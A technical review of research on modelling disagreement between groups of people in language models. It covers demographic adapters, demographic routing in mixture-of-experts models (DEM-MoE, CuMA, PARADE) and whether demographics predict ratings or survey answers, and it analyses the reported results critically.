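A shared base model with a small adapter for each group resembles the blend, since the base captures what the groups have in common. But the threshold of 50 is for estimating a single average, and an adapter has thousands of weights. What it learns from one question can apply to others, so the data needed need not grow in proportion to the number of weights. Still, a few dozen comparisons are unlikely to be enough without strong limits on how far those weights can move.

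*A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general version for many clients that each hold their own data. The best worst-case results come from training one pooled model when clients differ by less than a certain amount, and from training each client's model separately when they differ by more. The proof requires a smooth, strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point. Neural networks don't have such a loss.

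Experiments with adapters have found that sharing one across groups is competitive with training separate ones. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) trained adapters to predict value judgments in Chinese, Indonesian and Sinhala. One shared adapter averaged 79.6% accuracy, compared with 77.0% for three separate ones. The shared adapter scored 2.8 points higher in Indonesian and 5.6 higher in Sinhala, but 0.3 lower in Chinese.

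*CoCoA* (2026) compared one joint adapter for ten language settings with ten separate adapters. The joint adapter reduced a cultural bias score about 91% as much as the separate ones did. On a second score, where 50 means balance between the local culture and others, the separate adapters reached 50.3 and the joint one overshot to 56.2. Part of the overshoot came from the joint adapter's poorly chosen default training weights, since separate adapters with the same weights reached 53.5. The remaining 2.7 points are consistent with interference between the settings, though the experiment did not isolate the cause.

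## Experiments that give groups of raters their own layers or experts

The theory does not settle whether members of a demographic group judge texts similarly enough for a group-specific component to learn from them. Researchers have tested this by giving a model a text and some information about one rater, then having it predict that person's score, such as how toxic they found a Reddit comment or how polite they found an email.

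Rating prediction is the cleanest available test of a group-specific architecture. Researchers can check every prediction against the rating a known person gave, so they don't need an automated judge. Several people rate each text, so differences between texts can't explain their disagreements. The output is a single number, so the length and polish of a generated answer can't affect the score. Researchers can also move raters to different groups without changing the rest of the network.

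### Real groups against random ones

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, started from a multi-annotator model, a design that Davani and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. A shared encoder (here RoBERTa, a small language model) turns a comment into a vector $h$. Each rater $a$ has their own output layer $W_a$, which turns $h$ into a prediction of that person's judgment. The 2023 experiment put another layer, $G_g$, between the two for each demographic group $g$:

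$$\text{without groups: } W_a h \qquad\qquad \text{with groups: } W_a\,G_{g(a)}\,h$$

Each woman's ratings train her own $W_a$, and all the women's ratings train the layer they share. The dataset contains 111,780 ratings of 22,360 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, given by 5,002 people in the United States, or about 22 ratings per person. The team reduced the five-point scale to toxic or not toxic and tested groups by gender, age, education and sexual orientation, one attribute at a time.

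The experiment compared three versions of the model: one without group layers, one with layers for the real groups, and one with layers for random groups, made by shuffling raters while keeping the group sizes the same. The random-group version has as many weights as the real-group version, so only the demographic information can make the real-group version better.

The scores below are macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives both labels equal weight. Higher is better.

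| Raters | No group layers | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| Aged 35–44 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 65.2 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and for most groups the random version had the highest average. The sample had only 23 non-binary raters, and their scores varied by six or seven points between runs.

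The group layers were linear. If a rater's output layer comes directly after the group layer, the product $W_aG_g$ is a matrix of the same size as $W_a$, so the group layer can't express anything that the rater's own layer couldn't. It can help only by letting the model use the ratings of a group's members to predict each other's. This could have helped a lot, since even the smaller version of RoBERTa outputs a vector of 768 numbers, and 768 weights can't be estimated well from 22 ratings. If women, or people aged 25 to 34, had judged toxicity in a distinctive way, sharing should have improved the predictions.

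Other studies do find that groups differ on average in what they call toxic. Treating a group's average as a description of its individual members is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men find a comment toxic, and half the raters are women and half are men. A model that ignores gender predicts "toxic" for everyone and is right 55% of the time. A model that is given each rater's gender is right 60% of the time for women but can do no better than 50% for men, so its overall accuracy is still 55% despite the ten-point gap between the groups. Knowing the group improves accuracy only when most members of one group find a comment toxic and most members of the other don't.

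The experiment had a narrow scope. Every rater already had their own layer, so the experiment measured what group membership adds once a model has some of a person's own ratings. It also treated each attribute separately, although being a man may mean something different for a man with a doctorate than for one who left school early. The comments were unpleasant in a general way rather than aimed at the groups under study. Orlikowski and colleagues expect larger benefits from modelling groups when the content concerns the raters' own groups.

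### DEM-MoE

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, addressed the problem of single attributes with a mixture-of-experts. Their model, DEM-MoE, routes each rating according to the text, the rater and the rater's whole demographic profile. (CuMA, which Sun and colleagues tested against surveys, also has a demographic router.)

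The ModernBERT encoder produces the text embedding. The rater and each of their attributes, such as age or race, have their own learned embeddings. Each of these is a normal distribution from which the model draws a sample during training. A penalty pulls the distributions towards a common default, so the embedding of someone with few ratings should stay close to it. The model joins the text, rater and demographic embeddings into one vector, $x=[e_{\text{text}};\,e_{\text{rater}};\,e_{\text{demo}}]$. The router uses $x$ to score the experts in the usual way and keeps the top two or three, and a final linear layer turns their combined output into a rating.

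The main training loss is the squared error of the predicted rating. Besides the penalties on the embeddings, four terms shape the experts. One discourages very uneven use of the experts without requiring equal use. An orthogonality term pushes the experts' outputs on the same input in different directions, and a variance term makes the router's scores differ more between inputs. The last term compares how groups within an attribute, such as men and women, use the experts, and should encourage them to use different ones. Xu and colleagues found that groups came to rely on different experts, most clearly by race on the politeness data. This is weak evidence that the groups judge differently, because the training objective encourages the pattern.

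They tested the model on five datasets. Four contain ratings of one quality each: the toxicity of social media comments, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, and the safety of chatbot replies to hostile users. For the fifth, raters read excerpts from real consultations about prostate cancer, imagined being the patient, and judged how well the doctor communicated. They measured mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual rating, separately for each attribute.

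In the table, a profile is a full combination of recorded attributes. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

| Dataset | Raters | Raters per profile | Agreement | Raters shared by training and test | DEM-MoE's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 17,172 | 6.8 | 0.27 | 40% | Best for every attribute |
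| Offensiveness | 262 | 1.5 | 0.29 | 92% | Best except for race |
| Doctor's communication | 589 | 1.2 | 0.29 | 87% | Best except for gender, where it tied |
| Politeness | 506 | 1.7 | 0.44 | 91% | Tied with the best for gender and education |
| Safety | 123 | 2.6 | 0.24 | 85% | Worse than a fine-tuned Llama |

DEM-MoE did best where raters disagreed and their demographics predicted their ratings. Raters disagreed most on the safety data, but DEM-MoE lost there. Demographics had the least influence on those ratings, so the router had little information to use. On politeness, race was a strong predictor, but raters agreed more, so there was less variation to explain.

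Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, was the competitor closest in design to DEM-MoE. It predicts each rater's judgment from text, rater and group embeddings, then lets a user choose the make-up of a "jury" and combine its members' predicted verdicts. Xu and colleagues' version passes the same three kinds of embedding through one dense network, so comparing it with DEM-MoE comes close to isolating the effect of the experts. Jury learning was often second best but did much worse on toxicity.

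Xu and colleagues argue that extra capacity doesn't explain their results, because several larger models did worse. For example, the fine-tuned Llama had 3.4 million trainable weights, compared with DEM-MoE's 2.5 million. But jury learning had 0.49 million, a fifth of DEM-MoE's total, so capacity could still explain the difference between those two models, which is the most important comparison. Some of the other baselines were also weak. On the doctor data, the fine-tuned Llama's average error was between 0.84 and 0.92 points, depending on the attribute, while always guessing the mean rating gave an error of 0.87 in a separate experiment on the same dataset.

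The 2025 paper reports no run with raters assigned to random profiles and no run without the rater embeddings, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from demographics, from recognising individuals, or from having several experts. The closest test compares raters who appeared in training with raters who didn't, who all get the same default rater embedding. DEM-MoE matched or beat jury learning and a text-only model for both groups. But this test averaged the predictions for each text before scoring them, and averages can be accurate when the individual predictions are not.

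The toxicity result is the best evidence for the design because most of the test raters were new, so the model could not have relied on their past ratings. Repeating the experiment with profiles shuffled among raters would show whether the demographics were responsible for the result.

Nobody has yet confirmed the original DEM-MoE results. In the only independent re-run, *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained DEM-MoE on yes-or-no labels from three datasets, two of them from the same collections as the offensiveness and safety data. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on offensive and inoffensive cases, was 50.5%, where chance is 50%. BERT, an older language model, reached 54.3% from the text alone and 57.3% with a written description of the rater. DEM-MoE's estimates of how many people would find a text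 offensive had a correlation of only 0.03 with the true shares, compared with about 0.65 for BERT. DEM-MoE learned so little about the texts that it probably failed to train, so the re-run is weak evidence about whether routing by group works. The model has about 15 settings to tune, including separate penalty weights for three phases of training, and the change to yes-or-no labels may have made them unsuitable.

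Xu and colleagues also added artificial ratings to the training set, made by having a language model rate texts while posing as people with particular demographic profiles. This reduced errors on offensiveness and safety, did little for politeness, and didn't help with the doctor data. Randomly chosen profiles helped more than profiles selected to represent distinct clusters of raters, which suggests that the benefit didn't come from covering the right groups.

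### Profiles that identify individuals

In the doctor dataset, 589 raters have 478 different profiles, so most raters share their profile with few others, if any. A model trained on their ratings can therefore use a profile almost as an identifier for an individual rater.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, showed that language models do this. They combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B using LoRA and an output layer like a reward model's. All raters shared the same weights. In different versions, a line before the text gave the rater's race, age, gender and education, or an arbitrary ID number, or both, or neither.

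On new texts rated by people who were in the training data, adding demographics improved the predictions on all five tasks. Adding the rater's ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID made no further difference. For raters who were absent from training, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. Unlike an ID, demographics should help predict the ratings of new people if the model has learned a demographic pattern.

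The team then split the familiar raters by how common their profiles were. Nearly all the improvement came from people whose combination of attributes was unique. For people with common profiles, such as white women in their fifties with a college degree, demographics gave no consistent gain. The model had learned how particular people rate and was using their profiles to identify them. Mistral 7B also did better with IDs than with demographics on the two tasks where the team tested it.

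The same shortcut may explain part of DEM-MoE's success. In three of its datasets, there are fewer than two raters per profile, and about nine in ten raters appear in both training and test. DEM-MoE also receives rater embeddings, which give it a second way of identifying individual raters. A shuffle that gave raters a new profile for each rating would remove identity information along with the demographics, and could make demographics look useful when the model was only identifying individuals. The 2023 random control avoids this problem because each rater keeps the same random group throughout.

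The 2025 result also has limits, because the models tested on new people learned from only 86 to 1,036 raters per dataset, which leaves a few for each combination of four attributes. Black women over 60 might share a pattern that a model can't learn from three of them. Orlikowski and colleagues also note that people with unusual profiles may have unusual experiences, which could make demographics more informative for them. Even so, a developer can't count on a demographic profile to predict a new user's judgments.

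On texts the raters disagreed on, the model given ID numbers came closest to the real spread of ratings, as measured by earth mover's distance. A single shared adapter could represent disagreement among more than a thousand people without separate weights, once its input identified them. This fits the mathematical argument that information about the person matters more than dividing the network, though studies that give each user a private adapter test separate weights more directly.

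### When demographics help strangers

Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, studied when demographics improve predictions for people the model hasn't seen. They split a hate-speech dataset into training and test sets in 1,400 random ways, with no comment or rater in both. For each split, they trained a simple classifier with and without demographic embeddings.

The improvement was largest when raters mostly agreed in the training data and disagreed in the test data. Agreement in the training data makes it easier to learn what different people have in common, and disagreement in the test data leaves more for demographics to explain. More training data and more overlap between the profiles in the two sets also helped. Together, these four factors accounted for 19% of the variation in the improvement.

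One favourable division shows how large the effect could be. The measure is AUC, the probability, as a percentage, that the model scores a randomly chosen hateful example above a randomly chosen non-hateful one.

| Model | Text only | Shuffled demographics | Real demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 64.7 | 64.5 | 66.0 |
| Fine-tuned BERTweet | 78.0 | 77.9 | 78.2 |

Real demographics worked better than shuffled ones, and the model couldn't have been recognising individuals because the raters were new to it. But the improvement was only 1.3 points for the simple classifier and 0.2 for BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets. Switching from the simple classifier to BERTweet without any demographics gained 13 points. The data split was also unusual, with more than three times as much disagreement in the test set as in the training set. On a split where both sets had similar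 levels of disagreement, demographics made no difference to either model.

Cai and Zafarani then built a small demographic adapter. They train a text-only classifier, freeze it, and add a correction $r$ that depends on both the text and the rater's demographics:

$$z=z_{\text{text}}+\alpha\, r,\qquad \alpha=\sigma\!\left(\frac{u-\tau}{T}\right)$$

Here $z$ holds the scores for each label and $u$ is the text model's uncertainty, from 0 to 1. The gate $\alpha$ opens when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and $T$ sets how sharply it opens. With the paper's settings for one model, $\tau=0.55$ and $T=0.08$, the gate lets through 0.3% of the correction when the text-only prediction is 99%, 27% when it is 90%, and 99% when it is 60%. Demographics can thus decide borderline cases without overturning clear ones.

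They compared this with the simpler method of placing learned demographic tokens before the text. They used the hate-speech data and POPQUORN, which was the source of the offensiveness data in the earlier experiments. Scores are again AUC.

| Model | Input | Hate speech, new raters | Offensiveness, familiar raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | Text only | 87.1 | 71.6 |
| | Demographic tokens | 87.2 | 73.9 |
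| | Demographic adapter | 87.4 | 75.7 |
| RoBERTa | Text only | 86.9 | 71.7 |
| | Demographic tokens | 86.8 | 71.5 |
| | Demographic adapter | 87.0 | 73.7 |

The adapter beat the tokens in all four comparisons, so design does make some difference. The gate doesn't explain the advantage, since removing it slightly raised BERTweet's score on hate speech, to 87.5. The advantage seems to come from keeping the demographic correction separate from the much stronger signal in the text. But the adapter improved on the text-only model by 0.2 to 0.3 points for new raters and by 2 to 4 points for familiar ones. This is what we would expect if much of the larger gain came from recognising individuals, although the two datasets also differ in other ways, and POPQUORN's creators deliberately chose texts that divide people.

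### Individuals, groups and crowds

Demographics could still help represent a population even if they predict individuals poorly. Wang and colleagues tested this with language models that judged whether a text was offensive, with or without the rater's profile. Some versions also had to reason explicitly about how the profile might affect the judgment. They scored the predictions for individuals, then averaged them by group and over all raters of a text.

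For individuals, profiles barely changed the balanced accuracy of models that received only a prompt, which stayed between 58.7% and 58.9%, and slightly lowered that of fine-tuned models. No single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people judged the same text. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

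Averages gave a more favourable picture. The mean squared error in the predicted share of people who would find a text offensive fell from 0.191 to 0.128 for prompted models when they had profiles and reasoned about them, and from 0.120 to 0.075 for fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple decomposition. If a model predicts the average judgment of $n$ people, the expected squared error is

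$$\text{model error}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of individual quirks that demographics can't explain. For a text that 40% of people find offensive, this variance is about 0.24. It swamps any improvement when $n=1$, but with 81 raters, the average number per text in one of the datasets, it falls to 0.003.

This argument is sound, but part of the measured improvement probably has a simpler cause. The fine-tuned models always output their most likely answer. Without profiles, that answer is the same for every rater of a text, so the predicted share of "yes" answers is either 0% or 100%. If the true share is 40%, the smallest possible squared error is 0.16, from predicting "no" for everyone. A model whose output varies with the profile might predict "yes" for 30% of the raters and have a squared error of only 0.01, even if those are the wrong raters. Shuffling the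 profiles between raters would show how much of the improvement comes from this, but Wang and colleagues report no such test.

Their other results suggest that real group knowledge has a small effect. When they measured only whether the model identified the majority view, the fine-tuned models' balanced accuracy was 68.4% without profiles and 68.6% with profiles and reasoning. Models that reasoned about profiles did identify which groups tend to find texts more offensive, but they were much worse at predicting when a group would depart from that tendency on a particular text, beating chance by less than four percentage points.

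### From ratings to preferred answers

A model that predicts ratings well may have learned little about which answers people prefer. Some people give low scores to everything, and knowing who they are improves predictions of their ratings but not of their choices between two answers. Such habits can account for much of the predictable variation. On the doctor data, Xu and colleagues included a baseline that used the identities of the raters and texts but not the words in the texts. Because all the test texts were new, the baseline could use little except each rater's habits, and it still beat the fine-tuned Llama.

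The raters also judged existing texts. Someone who finds a comment offensive may still want an assistant to translate it, explain it or help them reply. Two people who agree that it is offensive may want different kinds of help.

*Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) found significant demographic divides in people's preferences among language models' responses, and identified features of wording, such as tentative phrasing, that predicted the differences. The ecological fallacy applies here too, since two groups can differ in their average liking for tentative phrasing while most of the variation lies within each group.

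## Tests against national and cultural surveys

Demographics poorly predict how one rater will judge one comment, but they may better predict how a whole population answers. National surveys suit population-level prediction because thousands of people in each country answer the same questions. The most developed attempt to build survey groups into an architecture is CuMA (Cultural Mixture of Adapters), which Sun and colleagues designed to remedy the mean collapse in their theorem.

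### From a profile to two adapters

CuMA starts with a frozen language model, either Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B, and adds eight LoRA experts to two of the attention matrices in every layer. It writes each respondent's recorded attributes as a sentence, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". A second frozen model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, then turns that sentence into a vector $e_d$ of 1,024 numbers. Because this encoder is pretrained, similar profiles should get similar vectors even before CuMA trains on any survey answers.

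As the survey question passes through a layer, the router joins $e_d$ to each token's hidden state $h$ and scores the eight experts. It keeps the two with the highest scores, say $a$ and $b$, and rescales their weights to sum to 1:

$$h' = W_0h + g_a\,B_aA_a h + g_b\,B_bA_b h$$

The same question can therefore pass through different adapters for a Thai Buddhist and a Brazilian Catholic.

Sun and colleagues' main formula for the router uses a single matrix, $s=W_r[h;e_d]$, so each profile can only add a fixed amount to each expert's score, whatever the question. Their implementation instead uses a small two-layer network, which could learn that religion matters for a question about prayer but hardly at all for one about taxes.

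The survey data come from WorldValuesBench, a benchmark built from the World Values Survey. Sun and colleagues sampled 500,000 answers from people in 65 countries and used one-eleventh of them for testing. The model gets a respondent's profile, a question and the answer options, and learns to produce the letter of the option the respondent chose.

### Two ways for routing to collapse

Like most mixtures-of-experts, CuMA penalises its router during training for using the same few experts for everybody. It does this with a load-balancing term:

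$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lb}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average weight the router gives it, and $N$ is 8. The term equals 1 if all eight experts get equal use, and 4 if every token goes to the same two experts equally. Training multiplies the term by 0.01 and adds it to the main loss. The term does not depend on who the respondent is, so a router that spread each Thai respondent's tokens evenly over all eight experts would fully satisfy it.

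Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ReMix*, describe a different collapse that this term can't detect. A router may select several adapters for an input and then give one of them almost all the weight. They count the adapters that matter with the effective support size:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i \pi_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i^2}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the weight on adapter $i$. Two adapters weighted 0.5 and 0.5 count as 2, but weights of 0.9 and 0.1 count as 1.22, and 0.99 and 0.01 as 1.02. They tracked the last layer of MixLoRA, a mixture of LoRA adapters with a router that reads only the hidden state, while it trained on school mathematics problems. In the worst case at each step, the count fell from about 4 to 1 within 1,000 steps and never recovered. Different inputs had different dominant adapters, so overall use could still look balanced.

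Qiu and colleagues also prove that routers with random starting weights tend to concentrate in this way. Their worked example uses weights with a standard deviation of 1, more than 20 times the usual scale for a layer of that width. One adapter nearly always dominates at that scale, so the training curve is better evidence. To fix the problem, they give every selected adapter the same fixed weight and train the router by reinforcement learning, which raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 61.9% with MixLoRA to 65.7%.

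In CuMA, one dominant adapter per input would do limited harm, since the design is roughly meant to provide a single adapter for people like the Thai respondent. The second adapter would just waste computation. It would be worse if the same adapter dominated for everyone, but Sun and colleagues have evidence against that. Different demographic groups shared 18.2% of their experts when given the same survey question, compared with 76.4% for the same mathematics problem. Two pairs drawn at random from eight experts would share 25% on average, so the router does respond to the profile.

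They also averaged expert use by country and found that the countries formed clusters resembling Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map. This result is less informative than it looks because the frozen encoder probably gives similar vectors to culturally similar countries, and even an untrained router would preserve some of that similarity.

### Accuracy and distance from the survey

Sun and colleagues report two main measures for the survey task. Accuracy is the share of individual answers the model gets right. Earth mover's distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the scale, to turn the model's distribution of answers into the human one.

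Accuracy and distance can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose a group's answers to a four-point question split 10–40–40–10. A model that always picks the second option is right 40% of the time, and its distance from the group's answers is 0.23, on a scale where 1 means moving everyone from one end to the other. A model that spreads its probability evenly is right 25% of the time but has a smaller distance, 0.10.

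| Method | Weights trained | Llama accuracy | Llama distance | Qwen3 accuracy | Qwen3 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0% | 32.42% | 0.397 | 31.68% | 0.385 |
| Profile in the prompt | 0% | 37.06% | 0.311 | 34.92% | 0.286 |
| Three examples from similar people | 0% | 27.50% | 0.251 | 28.08% | 0.230 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 45.25% | 0.221 | 45.54% | 0.223 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.37% | 34.30% | 0.254 | 40.06% | 0.270 |
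| MixLoRA | 3.01% | 45.20% | 0.244 | 43.50% | 0.290 |
| HydraLoRA | 2.31% | 46.50% | 0.235 | 45.36% | 0.279 |
| CuMA, rank 8 | 1.53% | 48.90% | 0.190 | 49.02% | 0.198 |
| CuMA, rank 64 | 4.15% | 50.46% | 0.187 | 50.64% | 0.188 |

HydraLoRA is another mixture of adapters that routes by content alone. CuMA did best on both measures with both models, and on Qwen3 it was 5.1 points more accurate than full fine-tuning. The two measures are only loosely related. The prompt with three examples made Qwen3 less accurate than it was with no help, but gave it a lower distance than LoRA, MixLoRA or HydraLoRA did.

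The headline distance of 0.188 also looks better than the results for separate cultures. Sun and colleagues divided the countries into nine clusters, and CuMA's distance on Qwen3 ranged from 0.197 for English-speaking countries to 0.281 for Central Asia, so no weighted average of the nine can be as low as 0.188. Sun and colleagues may have calculated the headline figure on pooled answers, where errors in opposite directions cancel. The plain average over clusters, 0.233, is a safer guide to how well the model represents each cluster.

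The number of trainable weights doesn't explain CuMA's lead, since even its rank-8 version beat full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. But the comparison with other adapters is uneven. Eight rank-8 adapters have as many weights as one rank-64 adapter, 0.37% of the model. The rank-8 version of CuMA trains 1.53%, so about three quarters of its trainable weights must be in the routers. MixLoRA trains about as many weights as eight rank-64 adapters contain, so almost none can be in its router. CuMA's router therefore seems to be much bigger than MixLoRA's, as well as having better input. A single shared adapter of rank 512 would be the obvious control, since it would match the size of the full version's eight experts, but Sun and colleagues don't report one.

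Sun and colleagues also do not state outright whether the other trained models received the profile. Their template for the survey task puts it in the prompt, and they describe no other template for the baselines, so the baselines probably received the same information as text. If so, CuMA gets the profile twice, once as text and once as a vector.

### What the profile in the router contributes

Sun and colleagues removed parts of CuMA on Qwen3 to see which ones mattered:

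| Version | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Full CuMA | 50.64% | 0.1876 |
| No profile in the router | 47.08% | 0.1965 |
| No profile in the router and no load balancing | 45.26% | 0.2657 |
| No profile in the prompt | 44.26% | 0.3060 |
| No profile and no routing | 32.15% | 0.3518 |

Removing the profile from the router lowers accuracy by 3.56 points but raises the distance by only 0.009. Removing load balancing as well raises the distance by another 0.069, nearly eight times as much. Most of the improvement in matching the population therefore depends on the load-balancing penalty used in training, which contains no information about anyone. It is unclear why using the experts evenly should help so much, and Sun and colleagues didn't test the full model with only the penalty removed.

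The version of CuMA with no profile in its router still beats MixLoRA by 3.6 points in accuracy, and its distance is 0.197 against MixLoRA's 0.290. So about half of CuMA's accuracy advantage over MixLoRA, and about nine tenths of its distance advantage, must come from something other than demographic routing.

The profile matters more in the prompt than in the router. Replacing the profile in the prompt with a generic instruction lowered the score by 6.38 points and raised the distance by 0.118. Sun and colleagues call this version "w/o Semantic Routing" and may also have removed the hidden state from the router, so the change to the prompt may not account for the whole drop.

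*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) measures a model's response to a country by comparing its distance from the survey with and without that country in the prompt. By the same method, adding a profile to the untrained Qwen3's prompt reduces the distance by 0.099, while adding it to CuMA's router, when the prompt already contains it, reduces the distance by 0.009. The starting points differ, and the second gain is harder to get, but a designer choosing between the two would start with the prompt. CuMA is also slower. On Qwen3, the rank-8 version took 125 milliseconds to produce its first token, compared with 46 for plain LoRA.

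### An independent re-run

In *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) retrained CuMA alongside their own method, PARADE. They used the World Values Survey, eight demographic attributes and three base models, with the same data split and answer format for every method. Each cell below gives accuracy, then earth mover's distance.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Ministral-3-8B |
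|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 37.9%, 0.330 | 40.2%, 0.344 | 37.0%, 0.332 |
| Profile in the prompt | 37.4%, 0.266 | 40.3%, 0.272 | 38.9%, 0.233 |
| LoRA | 48.1%, 0.288 | 46.8%, 0.318 | 47.9%, 0.306 |
| MixLoRA | 48.3%, 0.284 | 47.7%, 0.304 | 48.6%, 0.281 |
| CuMA | 46.6%, 0.248 | 47.9%, 0.234 | 49.4%, 0.208 |
| PARADE | 48.4%, 0.172 | 48.9%, 0.176 | 47.7%, 0.131 |

Sun and colleagues reported that CuMA beat LoRA by 16 points in accuracy on Llama. In the re-run, CuMA trailed LoRA by 1.5 points on Llama and led by 1.1 and 1.5 points on the other two models. The original LoRA baseline was probably undertrained. It did worse on Llama than putting the profile in the prompt, and the learning rate that Sun and colleagues list for Llama, $5\times10^{-6}$, is low for adapters.

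CuMA's lower earth mover's distance held up, but LoRA predicted individuals' answers about as well. Cao and colleagues take one predicted answer per respondent and combine the answers into a population distribution. If a model gives everyone the same answer to a question, its average error for individuals equals its earth mover's distance for the population, because both measure the average distance between the human answers and that one answer. For LoRA, the two numbers are almost identical, at 0.298 and 0.288 on Llama, 0.320 and 0.318 on Qwen3.5, and 0.308 and 0.306 on Ministral. LoRA must therefore have given nearly everyone the same answer, as it would if it had no profile to use.

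In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) took 31 questions from the same survey in 14 countries and found that 50% of people's answers matched the most common one. A table of the most common answers would therefore be right about half the time on those questions, without a language model. CuMA's original accuracy was also about half. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the question sets differ, but any claim to predict people's values should be checked against such a table, which Sun and colleagues don't include.

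CuMA varies its answers from person to person, which brings their overall distribution closer to the human one. As with the offensiveness ratings, this can happen even if the answers are matched to the wrong people. Neither team reports a run with profiles shuffled between respondents, which would show how much of the improvement depends on correct demographics.

PARADE drops the router altogether. It trains one small adapter for each attribute value, such as "woman", "Catholic" or "Brazil", and adds together the ones that apply:

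$$\Delta W(g)=\sum_{(d,v)\in g} w_d\,\Delta W_{d,v}$$

where $g$ is the profile, $v$ is its value on dimension $d$, and $w_d$ is a learned weight for that dimension. With 60 countries, three age groups and two genders, this takes 65 adapters instead of 360. A further shared adapter learns only the answer format, from questions paired with random answers. The sum assumes that attributes act more or less independently, so PARADE can't easily represent a case in which being religious means one thing in Poland and another in Egypt.

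PARADE had the lowest distance on all three models, but its accuracy was only 0.3 points above LoRA's on Llama, 2.1 points above on Qwen3.5, and slightly below on Ministral. Small changes in training again moved the distance far more than the accuracy. On Ministral, removing the answer-format adapter raised the distance from 0.131 to 0.173 and raised accuracy by 0.6 points. On a second survey collection, SocioBench, a prompting method that expands the profile into a backstory had a lower distance than PARADE on Ministral (0.163 versus 0.172) without training any weights.

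### New profiles, new countries and new questions

Within each cultural cluster, Sun and colleagues also excluded certain combinations of attributes, such as age, gender and education within a country, from training, then tested on those alone. CuMA's accuracy on Qwen3 fell by 2.5 points, from 50.6% to 48.1%. Accuracy fell by 9.1 points for HydraLoRA (to 36.2%), by 7.7 points for LoRA (to 32.4%), and by 14.5 points for P-Tuning v2, which trains a set of shared prompt vectors (to 30.5%).

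The baselines' drops are hard to believe. A model that had learned only the most common answer to each question would do almost as well on a new mix of familiar attributes, yet two of the baselines fell to about the level of the untrained model. Cao and colleagues ran a similar test and found no such drop. On Llama, LoRA fell from 48.1% to 47.2%, MixLoRA from 48.3% to 47.5%, and CuMA from 46.6% to 46.3%. Any properly trained model seems to handle new combinations easily, so doing so is weak evidence for demographic routing.

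This is also an easy kind of generalisation, because the held-out people live in countries and answer questions that the model trained on. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) tested the harder cases of new countries and new questions, using models fine-tuned on national answer distributions. New questions, which are the normal case for a chatbot, were generally more difficult than new countries.

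### Training on the distribution itself

CuMA learns from one person's answer at a time. A simpler approach skips individuals and trains a single shared model to reproduce the percentages. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with Llama-3.2-1B, a model about an eighth the size of CuMA's, on 1,506 questions from American surveys by the Pew Research Center. For each question $x$, the loss is

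$$-\sum_{v} P(v\mid x)\,\log Q(v\mid x)$$

where $P$ is the share of respondents who chose option $v$ and $Q$ is the model's probability for it. The loss is lowest when the two distributions match.

Training reduced the average earth mover's distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model hadn't seen, close to the 0.12 on its training questions. Jo also tried a simple correction that leaves the weights unchanged and divides all the model's raw scores by one number, the temperature. This reduced the distance to 0.17. Adjusting the model's confidence, with no new knowledge of Americans, therefore achieves more than half of the improvement. The rest must come from changing which answers the model favours.

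Jo then trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others, and results improved for nearly every pairing. Training on COVID-19 or politics helped most with questions about trust in institutions, which suggests that the model learned some real connections between opinions. Part of the transfer, however, probably comes from the model becoming less overconfident, which would help with every topic.

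Training also had side effects. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the survey-trained model became less certain and less accurate in nearly all of the 15 subjects Jo shows. Spreading probability over several options suits opinion questions but not factual ones, such as those about chemistry. In a second experiment, Jo trained the model on open-ended answers from the game show *Family Feud*. Its knowledge scores rose, but it began to cut stories short and tell jokes without punchlines.

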